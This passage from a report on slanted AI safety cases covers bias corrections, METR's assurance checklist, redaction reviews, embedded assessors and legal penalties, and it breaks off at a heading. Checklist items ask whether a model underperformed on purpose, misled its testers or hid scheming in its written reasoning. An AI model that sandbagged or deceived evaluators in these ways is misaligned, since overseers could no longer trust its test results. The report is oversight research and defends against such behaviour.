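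Rebecca Turner and colleagues tried this on eight studies of anti-D, an injection that stops some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one was a randomised trial. Before the adjustment, the injection appeared to cut the odds of developing the antibodies to 0.28 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46). Afterwards the figure was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The estimate moved about 10% in the treatment's favour, while its variance nearly tripled. Marking down the benefit simply because the studies were weak would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

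The same method gives a useful result for the fictional chatbot, which solved 22 of 100 laboratory problems on one attempt each and without tools. By luck alone, its true score under those conditions could be anywhere from about 14 to 30. Suppose experts think that the weak elicitation lowered the score by 5 to 25 points. That is a shift of 15 points, give or take 10:

adjusted score: 22 + 15 = 37

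standard error: √(4.1² + 10²) ≈ 10.8

The 95% interval is now roughly 16 to 58, which includes the experts' threshold of 50. The developer's claim to be safely below the threshold no longer holds, even though the best estimate is still well below it. In the hypothetical from an earlier section, the chatbot would score 61 with better tools. Even the wider interval excludes that score, because experts can only allow for the biases they think of, at sizes they find plausible.

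Turner and colleagues assume that the different biases are independent, and warn that the real uncertainty is larger if they tend to occur together. They also say that their method, which can correct for a weak test, does not cover publication bias or selective reporting, so it cannot correct for tests that were left out. A reader should deal with those two problems first. Using the method also takes time, because for each study one person spent at least three hours on the checklist and every assessor needed about two hours more.

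The assessors in the anti-D example were the four people who had designed the method. Their separate results were close, from 0.25 to 0.31, but people with similar training may make the same mistakes. A follow-up, *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, found that experts agreed considerably more when they first saw data on the size of bias in earlier trials. That would be a good reason to collect such data for AI, although agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right.

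An approach that takes less work is to give each kind of study a fixed weight. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes one scheme in which a randomised trial counts fully, a study based on a patient registry counts half, and a series of individual cases counts a fifth. An overseer could do the same with developers' own tests, outside tests and staff surveys. But a lower weight makes a result count for less without adjusting the result itself, so it doesn't move a score of 22 towards 37.

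### Assuming the worst about what the reader doesn't know

Bayes' rule needs a starting opinion, and with few or no failures on record, the answer depends heavily on that opinion. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the reader state only what they are prepared to defend, such as "I am 50% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000". The method then uses whichever starting opinion consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

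Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, prove what this worst case looks like. Suppose the reader wants to know whether the failure rate is below some limit *p*, and has confidence *θ* that it is at most a stricter target *ε*. With no failures in *n* runs, the worst case puts all of *θ* exactly at the target and everything else just above the limit:

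confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

If the safeguard with 300 clean runs has a failure-rate limit of 1% and a target of 0.1%, a reader who was 50% confident beforehand that it met the target ends up at least 94% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. With the same test results, the minimum is 63% for a reader who began at 10% and 99% for one who began at 90%.

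Zhao and colleagues get a similarly wide spread for self-driving cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers. The conservative method requires only 69 million miles if the assessor starts with a 90% belief that the cars are a hundred times safer than humans, and 476 million if that belief is 10%. The method is conservative about the shape of the assessor's prior belief, but the belief itself can still be overconfident.

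If the reader of a safety case takes the 90% starting estimate from the developer's account of its own careful engineering, the developer's slant carries into a calculation that looks rigorous. The reader should get that figure from something the developer did not write.

The method also assumes that the report of 300 clean runs is accurate. If ten failures had been excluded, the version of the formula for tests with failures would put the worst-case confidence at practically zero. Salako and Zhao's extension allows for correlated runs. With a 70% belief that the software is faultless and a 10% suspicion that failures come in clusters, worst-case confidence can never pass about 87.5%, however long the testing lasts. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) applies the approach to how likely the software is to run without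 failure in future, but these extensions still need an accurate count of failures.

### The case against numbers

These calculations concern one result or a set of similar ones, but some researchers have tried to compute a single figure for confidence in a whole safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2016), of NASA, examined 12 such techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found that nine gave implausible answers in some cases. They could not reproduce a worked example for two of the others, and the example for the last was unsuitable for building a test.

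In a safety argument covering 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence about one hazard from strong to nearly worthless. The score for the overall safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence on the other hazards outweighed the bad. They then relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell to 0.08. A developer could raise its score under this technique just by splitting its hazards into smaller ones.

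With another technique, reducing confidence that the developer had found all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%. This result is implausible because someone who thought the list of hazards was worthless would not be 86% sure that the system was safe.

Graydon and Holloway object that hardly anyone has tested whether these techniques work, and that readers can trust a precise figure more than they should. They do not reject probability theory itself. They suggest checking whether different people get similar answers from the same argument, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The first check alone would not be enough, because a technique that always returned "medium" would pass it.

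Bloomfield and Rushby developed the *Assurance 2.0* framework that the DeepMind reviewers used. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they defend numbers in a supporting role, putting a figure on confidence only after a reviewer has checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters. They point out that words can mislead too, as when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

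They also withdraw their earlier methods for general use. One multiplied the confidence in each sub-claim, and the other added up the doubts. With 20 sub-claims at 95% each, multiplying gives an overall confidence of 36%, and adding the doubts gives zero. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* had warned that confidence could fall towards zero this way in a realistic case about cyber misuse. The new method takes account of why an argument has several sub-claims. If two of them separately support the same point, the second now raises confidence instead of lowering it.

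Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the new method is not vulnerable to the NASA counterexamples. That is an improvement, but the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for would come from trying the method on many real cases and comparing the scores with what happened.

The simple calculations in this section have a similar weakness, because nobody knows how often an unsafe AI model would pass a given test. If the figure is 30% instead of 10%, the ratio for the best of five tries drops from 2.4 to 1.2, which is barely evidence. The arithmetic is most useful for identifying which unknown matters most. Here the overseer should find out how often unsafe models pass the test before arguing about whether the ratio is 2.4 or 3.7.

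### Discounts that punish honesty

Suppose half of developers run the test once and half run it five times, and an overseer who can't tell them apart applies the ratio of 3.7 to every reported pass. A pass should give 90% confidence if the developer tested once and 71% if it tested five times, but the overseer ends up with 79% for both. The discount is right on average, but it shifts credit from developers that test once to those that keep trying. If overseers keep applying it, developers that test once have a reason to start testing more often, which would make the discount too small.

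An overseer who discounts only the problems a developer admits penalizes disclosure. A company that discloses ten excluded runs gets a bound of 5.4%, while one that excludes ten without disclosing them gets 1%. Economic models of disclosure suggest that the overseer should instead assume that a developer who says nothing about exclusions may have made some.

Overseers can also count the same doubt twice. Anthropic's August rating for misalignment already included an allowance for the company's uncertainty. An overseer who raises the rating another step because companies are optimistic needs a reason to think that allowance was too small, and an average from another field, such as the antidepressant trials, doesn't provide one.

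### When to use a range, or no figure at all

A discount factor makes sense when the reader knows roughly how the developer selected its results and has a record of comparable tests to estimate from. Readers of AI safety cases rarely have both kinds of information. More often they know how much is missing but not what it would show, and then a range is more honest. For the safeguard with ten excluded runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is between 1% and 5.4%. A similar calculation was possible for Anthropic's staff survey, which had a missing answer and a broad lowest option.

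The overseer can then compare the range with the highest failure rate it would accept. If 6% would be acceptable, the ten runs don't matter. If the limit is 2%, the runs could change the decision, and the overseer should ask to see them. A developer that can't produce them could make a weaker claim, such as a failure rate below 6%, and add another safeguard to make up the difference. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests weakening the claim as one option when confidence in a strong claim is too low.

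Sometimes the reader can't give even a range for the discount. If the developer won't say how many times it ran a test, the likelihood ratio of a reported pass could be anything from 9 down to almost 1, and choosing a figure in between would hide the reader's ignorance. A test that an unsafe model would pass as easily as a safe one provides no evidence, whatever the discount. In either case, the overseer should set the result aside and judge the claim on whatever else supports it, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If nothing else supports it, the developer has not made its case, although the overseer still has no evidence that the model is dangerous.

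## What information does a reader need to correct for bias?

Most corrections for bias depend on facts that only the developer has. A reader needs to know how many times the developer ran a test to discount a passing result for repeated attempts, and what the testers tried to adjust a score for weak elicitation. A developer could set out most of these facts in a few pages. If it won't, its evidence may still support a weaker claim.

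### Seven facts to ask for

The right-hand column gives the most that a reader can conclude if the developer supplies everything except that fact.

| Fact | Slant it helps to correct | What the reader can conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| How many tests the developer ran, and which it dropped | Reporting only the best result | The system can produce the reported result at least once |
| Which plans and thresholds it fixed before testing | Thresholds and analyses chosen to fit the result | The score is accurate, but the reader needs a threshold from another source |
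| How hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability | Scores that are too low | The model can do at least this much |
| The full range of results | Averages that hide dangerous results | The worst result is at least as bad as the worst one published |
| How the tested system differs from the deployed one | Results that don't apply to the real product | The claim holds for the tested version |
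| Who inside the company disagreed, and about what | Overconfidence in the official view | The company's management is willing to assert the claim |
| What the developer redacted, and why | Removal of inconvenient text | Claims that don't depend on the missing text may still hold |

Readers need the full range of results because an average can hide a result that should stop a release. Suppose 20 of the fictional chatbot's 100 laboratory problems concern an especially dangerous procedure, and the chatbot solved 18 of those but only four of the other 80. Its overall score is 22, well below the experts' threshold of 50, even though it is very good at the dangerous procedure.

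A score reported without a description of the elicitation is only a lower bound on what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test. It will probably do about as well on similar questions, but it may do much better in real use, where people can try approaches that the testers never considered. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but a developer arguing for safety needs an upper bound, and a score comes close to one only if the testers tried hard to raise it.

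If reviewers know what the testers tried, they can judge whether a gap in the testing matters. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR noticed that Anthropic had published no results from very expensive set-ups, such as taking a vote over 1,000 attempts, and thought that such a set-up might let the model do hour-long software tasks reliably. But METR treated this as a minor issue, because the method would be impractical and hour-long tasks were still far below what sabotage would require.

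The reader needs to know what the developer planned and when it wrote the plan. METR advised Anthropic to make more predictions about how its models would perform, so that surprises would stand out. It also wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. A developer that does this before testing will find it much harder to explain away a bad result.

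A reader needs a list of the differences between the tested and deployed systems, because a general assurance that the two are similar is hard to check. If the fictional developer tested its chatbot without web search but free accounts include it, the score of 22 comes from a different system than the one free users will get.

Dissent is harder to ask about. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about Anthropic's sabotage report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. But employees can think a conclusion is wrong without thinking anyone broke a rule. An internal review is a better place to look for such disagreement. METR also read an unredacted draft of one by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

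### METR's assurance checklist

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that safety cases based on tests rest on many assumptions, which developers should state and justify. But developers may overlook their own assumptions or prefer not to draw attention to them. With an assurance checklist, the reviewer writes down the assumptions and the developer confirms or denies each one. METR used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.

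For Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR listed ten assumptions that it expected its own assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. In condensed form, METR wanted confirmation that:

- Nobody had trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability relevant to Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy or AI research.
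- The model had no surprising features that would substantially affect its dangerous abilities and that METR had not heard about.
- It did not do so much computation between one visible piece of text and the next that it could reason about complex behaviour unseen.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly clear or innocent. In particular, training had not penalised the model for writing about deception, scheming or cheating.
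- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose or try to mislead its testers at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen, and included the model's raw reasoning.
- Anthropic knew of no unusual reason why test results would mislead, and of no other information that researchers would consider essential.

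Several of these items cover only what Anthropic knew or had observed, so a company that had never looked could truthfully confirm them. METR fixed this for deliberate underperformance by also asking about monitoring, but it did not do the same for the last item.

METR built the list around the model and its abilities. It did not ask how often Anthropic had run each test, which results it had dropped, or when it had set its thresholds. An overseer could add those questions easily. For the chatbot, the developer might have to confirm three more statements:

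- "We ran the laboratory test once, on the version we plan to release."
- "We excluded no runs from the score of 22."
- "We set the threshold of 50 before we saw any results."

The company's records would show whether each of these is true, which makes them more credible than a statement of confidence.

#### Checking the answers

METR asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to its employees, which would let anyone who knew an answer was wrong object. After reading the answers, METR also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers who knew the subject. METR could contact those volunteers and other employees privately and speak to them one-on-one.

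At the time of writing, METR had managed to interview only one employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the company's answers. The procedure is good, but one interview is very little evidence. Suppose one answer is wrong and a fifth of the relevant staff know it. Interviewing one randomly chosen member of the relevant staff would have a 20% chance of revealing the error, while interviewing ten would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Volunteers also aren't a random sample, because people with doubts may be especially keen to talk or especially afraid to. An overseer with time for only a few interviews should choose people who worked on the part of training or testing that matters most to the argument.

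METR's follow-up to the checklist, a simple request for details, achieved more than the interview. It led Anthropic to correct its claim that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic later described in the public system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 how it had dealt with such pressure in three of its models.

The person who fills in such a form may not know everything that happened in training, and can decide for themselves what counts as "negligible". An overseer should therefore ask for a quantity, such as the share of training in which a grader could see the written reasoning, and for the record it came from.

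METR asked for more detail on five subjects and could not check everything it received. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of model misbehaviour but, after consulting Anthropic's researchers, decided that the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect. METR followed up on only some of the answers, so the rest could contain similar mistakes.

METR published the questions but could not publish the answers, so the public doesn't know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

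### Checking redactions

A reader who comes to a redacted passage can't tell whether the missing text matters, but someone who has seen both versions can. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR its sabotage report with and without the proposed redactions and asked it to comment publicly on four criteria:

- **Scope**, meaning what kind of material Anthropic had removed and how much. METR found relatively small cuts. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the status of its internal research.
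- **Justification**, meaning whether METR agreed with the published reasons for the cuts. METR agreed that the missing text fell under Anthropic's two stated reasons, misuse and commercial secrecy.
- **Balance** between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency. METR considered it reasonable, because publishing the text would have had little benefit or done harm.
- **Materiality**, meaning whether any of the missing text affected METR's disagreements with the report.

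An outside reader most needs to know whether redactions are material. METR found that only one group of redactions was material to its assessment. These covered confidential details supporting part of Anthropic's argument, that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7 and that Opus 4.1 was close to Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the details, and the final public version discloses that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed.

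Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, that METR found it relevant, and that METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold it. But a redaction review can show that hidden text is relevant without showing that it is true, and METR could not verify the estimate of computing power.

Anthropic also marked every cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic did not quietly remove material elsewhere in the report. The check can't detect a result that was never in the unredacted version. If the fictional developer left its score of 61 out of every draft, a reviewer comparing the drafts would find nothing wrong. To find the 61, the reviewer would need to see the test records or talk to someone who had.

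### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer and can look beyond the documents the developer has prepared. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) describes the aim as employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documentation. The paper recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They should cover at least how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment.

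Anthropic pledged that month to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Short stays had already uncovered several new vulnerabilities at each company. After testing Anthropic's monitors, METR in October published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research.

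METR's other published work on Anthropic that autumn was a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of the August risk report. The reviews appeared on 20 October and 5 November. But Anthropic does not give every assessor access to every model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

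OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out separate terms for each of the company's four outside assessors. The table combines those terms, as thezvi quotes them, with the assessors' announcements.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some staff | Six people for four months |
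| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | One run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Six weeks from early December |
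| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

These terms allow assessors to learn several of the seven facts. METR can look through the records of a whole training run for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Transluce can compare safety case documents with some of the underlying tests. But OpenAI selects much of the material, so an assessor may not find out what it wasn't shown. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

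Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain its conditions and limits publicly an essential part of the pilot. With that right, an assessor could tell readers if it asked OpenAI for a record of discarded tests and OpenAI refused. Readers could then be suspicious of a gap they would not otherwise know about.

#### Who may talk to staff

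OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

Apollo also can't freely publish what it learns from employees. Suppose an approved researcher mentions that the team discarded a worrying test. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

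The rule on attestation does less damage than the list of approved staff. It protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and readers can learn of a refusal. But readers cannot learn of an employee who stays silent because the company would have to know about the conversation, and people with bad news have the most reason to avoid one.

#### What the assessors can't publish

OpenAI may read Transluce's report before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings.

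Readers should interpret these two restrictions differently. The ban on internal-only results applies whatever Transluce finds, so the absence of those results isn't a sign that they were bad. OpenAI requests redactions after reading the draft, so its requests could depend on what a passage reveals. Apollo's terms address this by ruling out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable.

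The ban still leaves the public without evidence about an important source of risk, since incidents like the attack on Hugging Face can begin inside the company.

### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She wants interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". Someone who was there may be the only person who can tell an assessor about a document the assessor doesn't know to request.

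thezvi thinks the four partners are well chosen and the work is valuable, but adds that none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed make a similar complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce's description of its own access supports him on the main point.

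OpenAI replied, in comments also reported by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said the assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a process for obtaining statements about what they learn informally.

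Both sides may be right about the facts. An assessor with a narrow question may need only the relevant records, and deep access to one training run could be more useful than a superficial look at the whole company. But OpenAI helped decide which questions were worth asking. In a footnote, it acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than the broad misalignment survey METR had proposed in October. Finding no problems in one run would therefore be weak evidence about the others.

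Assessors may lack time as well as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) A developer could provide every document an assessor requests but leave too little time to read them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators within a developer may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

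### Which reasons for secrecy are good ones?

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more can't solve the whole problem, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. They propose giving auditors deep but secure access to these details, with four levels of assurance that range from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would remain reliable even against deception.

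Giving outsiders access creates security risks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Still, a developer has good reason not to send its most dangerous test results or the details of an unreleased model to every organisation that asks. That is a reason to have assessors work on the developer's premises and equipment, as Transluce will do, more than a reason to keep them away from the material. GovAI likewise argues that embedding assessors can allow deeper assessment under stronger security.

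Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold information than preventing misuse, because a leak would mainly hurt the company. It is still a legitimate reason, because a developer that had to publish its training methods would give them to rivals, possibly including less careful ones. But an auditor under a confidentiality agreement can see the methods without revealing them to rivals, so commercial secrecy seldom justifies withholding them from everyone outside the company.

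Some of the seven facts are more sensitive than others. The laboratory problems could help someone build a weapon, and the best elicitation methods could show people how to get more dangerous help from a model. The differences between two versions of a model may be valuable to a competitor. But a rival or a terrorist would learn almost nothing from the fact that the developer ran a test five times, excluded ten runs and set its threshold in March. The developer can also disclose how many staff disagreed, and on which claim, without naming them. If only two people worked on the claim, the developer could tell only the auditor.

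An overseer should therefore ask for the counts and dates first. They take little effort to provide and publishing them does almost no harm, so a refusal is hard to explain by security or commercial concerns. If the developer declines to publish a training method, which is much easier to explain, the overseer can ask for an outside expert to read it in confidence.

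## Which rules make developers and reviewers report honestly?

Knowing how many times a developer ran a test helps a reader only if the number is true. A developer has a stronger reason to give the true number if it would lose more than it gains by giving a false one, and an outside reviewer has a stronger reason to report bad news if it won't lose the job for doing so. Governments can change both incentives, but the laws they have passed so far do more to get documents published than to make slanted ones unprofitable.

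### When does slanting pay?

For a developer that cares only about money, slanting a safety case pays when:

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose releasing the fictional chatbot on time instead of late is worth $50 million, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will discover and prove the slant. The penalty then has to exceed $50 million / 0.1, or $500 million. The table shows how this minimum penalty changes with the chance of detection.

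| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion |
| 10% | $500 million |
| 25% | $200 million |
| 50% | $100 million |

Fifty million dollars is not much for a large AI company. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. Delaying a release would cost it only part of that each day, but a delay of several weeks could easily cost it more than $50 million.

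Ten per cent may also be optimistic, because penalising a slanted report takes several steps. If outsiders notice half of all slanted reports, a prosecutor pursues 40% of those, and a court finds against the developer in half of those cases, the overall chance is 10%. Raising the success rate of any step has the same effect as raising the fine by the same proportion.

California wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from its alleged misconduct. This adds little deterrence when detection is rare. If a developer gains $50 million from misconduct and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $500 million to make the misconduct unprofitable on average. If the developer must also surrender the $50 million when caught, the fine must still exceed $450 million.

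The formula leaves out a developer's other reasons to be accurate, such as keeping its regulator's trust, and it doesn't describe motivated reasoning. A large fine may still reduce sincere errors if it leads the developer to pay for internal checks that catch them.

### The penalties in force and on the way

The table compares the main rules for developers of frontier models, as they stood in November 2026.

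| Rule | Status | Largest penalty | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No annual audit, but the code of practice calls for outside evaluators in many cases |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | None |
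| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with some duties a year later | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | None | Yes, but with no standard for who may do it |

None of these rules requires a full safety case. The state laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

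With a 10% chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters only violations that gain the developer less than $100,000. California cut the maximum penalty in its bill from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Legislature's list of amendments. New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

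Even the original figures would have fallen far short of $500 million. Under the current figures, New York or Illinois would have to prove 168 violations to exceed that amount, and California more than 500. A court might count each misleading sentence or each day as a separate violation, but a developer deciding whether to slant a report probably won't expect that.

The European maximum fine is much higher, at 3 per cent of turnover, which is more than $500 million for a company with turnover above about $16.7 billion. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request. But the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a developer would rationally expect to pay less.

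#### Statements made in good faith

California and Illinois both exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith if it was also reasonable under the circumstances. The second condition matters because motivated reasoning is usually sincere. If the chatbot's developers honestly believed that the run that scored 61 was faulty, they would still need to show that discarding it was reasonable. That would be difficult if they had never checked the run that scored 22 for the same fault. Much will depend on how courts interpret "reasonable".

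California can also fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. The fines make formerly voluntary promises enforceable, but they also give cautious lawyers a reason to keep those promises vague. A developer can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate elicitation", but a regulator can easily check a promise to test every model with tools and at least ten attempts per problem. The law partly offsets this incentive by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

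#### Provisions that raise the chance of detection

Some less conspicuous provisions may encourage honest reporting more than the fines do. California requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of text it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can compare the two later. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in Illinois.

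California also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections could raise the chance of detection considerably, since these employees know which tests the team discarded.

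The legislature removed contractors from the protection, and the list of people an employee may tell does not include outside assessors. A researcher who tells an embedded assessor about a discarded test would have to look for protection in other law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. The state has yet to settle matters such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. Ziosi also wants California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. California has set the penalty, but the chance of detection is still very uncertain.

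#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess whether its controls work (quoted in The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). An independent board committee is to receive the auditor's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

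Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable. The signatories left open turning its steps into law later. Until then, the penalty in the formula is zero, except that a signatory that advertised its independent assessments and then arranged sham ones might face a claim of deception. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on a similar claim, that the company's public promises about safety were deceptive.

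### Tests that an unsafe product cannot profit from

An overseer can fine a developer after a slanted report, but it can also design the approval test so that a developer with an unsafe product has nothing to gain by taking it. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this for a regulator and a drug company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does.

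The company pays for the trial and earns revenue if the drug passes. A company that knows its product is bad will still apply if:

false-pass rate × revenue > cost of testing

To deter a company whose product should fail, the regulator needs a test with a false-pass rate below the cost of testing divided by the revenue from approval. If testing costs $1 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the limit is 0.1%. With a false-pass rate of 5%, a common standard in research, the company would spend $1 million for an expected revenue of $50 million.

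A regulator should therefore use a stricter test for a more profitable product, even if it is no more dangerous, because more developers will gamble on passing. Alternatively, the regulator could change the cost of applying or the revenue from passing. An application fee that brought the total cost to just over $50 million would make a 5% test strict enough, although it would also exclude small companies with safe products. Or the regulator could limit the first release to $20 million of revenue and ask for more evidence before lifting the limit.

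Bates and colleagues generalise that last option. The regulator lets the permitted revenue grow with the strength of the evidence, at a rate that gives an unsafe product no expected profit. The test from the previous discussion of discounts, which safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%, shows how this works. Start with a score of 1, multiply it by 9 after every pass and divide it by 9 after every fail. For an unsafe model, the expected score after one test is:

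0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1

The average stays at 1 no matter how many tests follow. If the regulator permits $1 million of revenue per point, an unsafe product earns $1 million on average, which is what the testing cost.

| Passes minus fails | Score | Permitted revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 million |
| 1 | 9 | $9 million |
| 2 | 81 | $81 million |
| 3 | 729 | $729 million |
| 4 | 6,561 | $1 billion (the whole market) |

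A safe model gains 0.8 of a pass per test on average, so it typically reaches the top row of revenue after about five tests. The method works only if every result counts towards the score and the tests are independent. A developer that could leave out failed tests would reach $1 billion with any model that sometimes passes.

#### What a developer doesn't know

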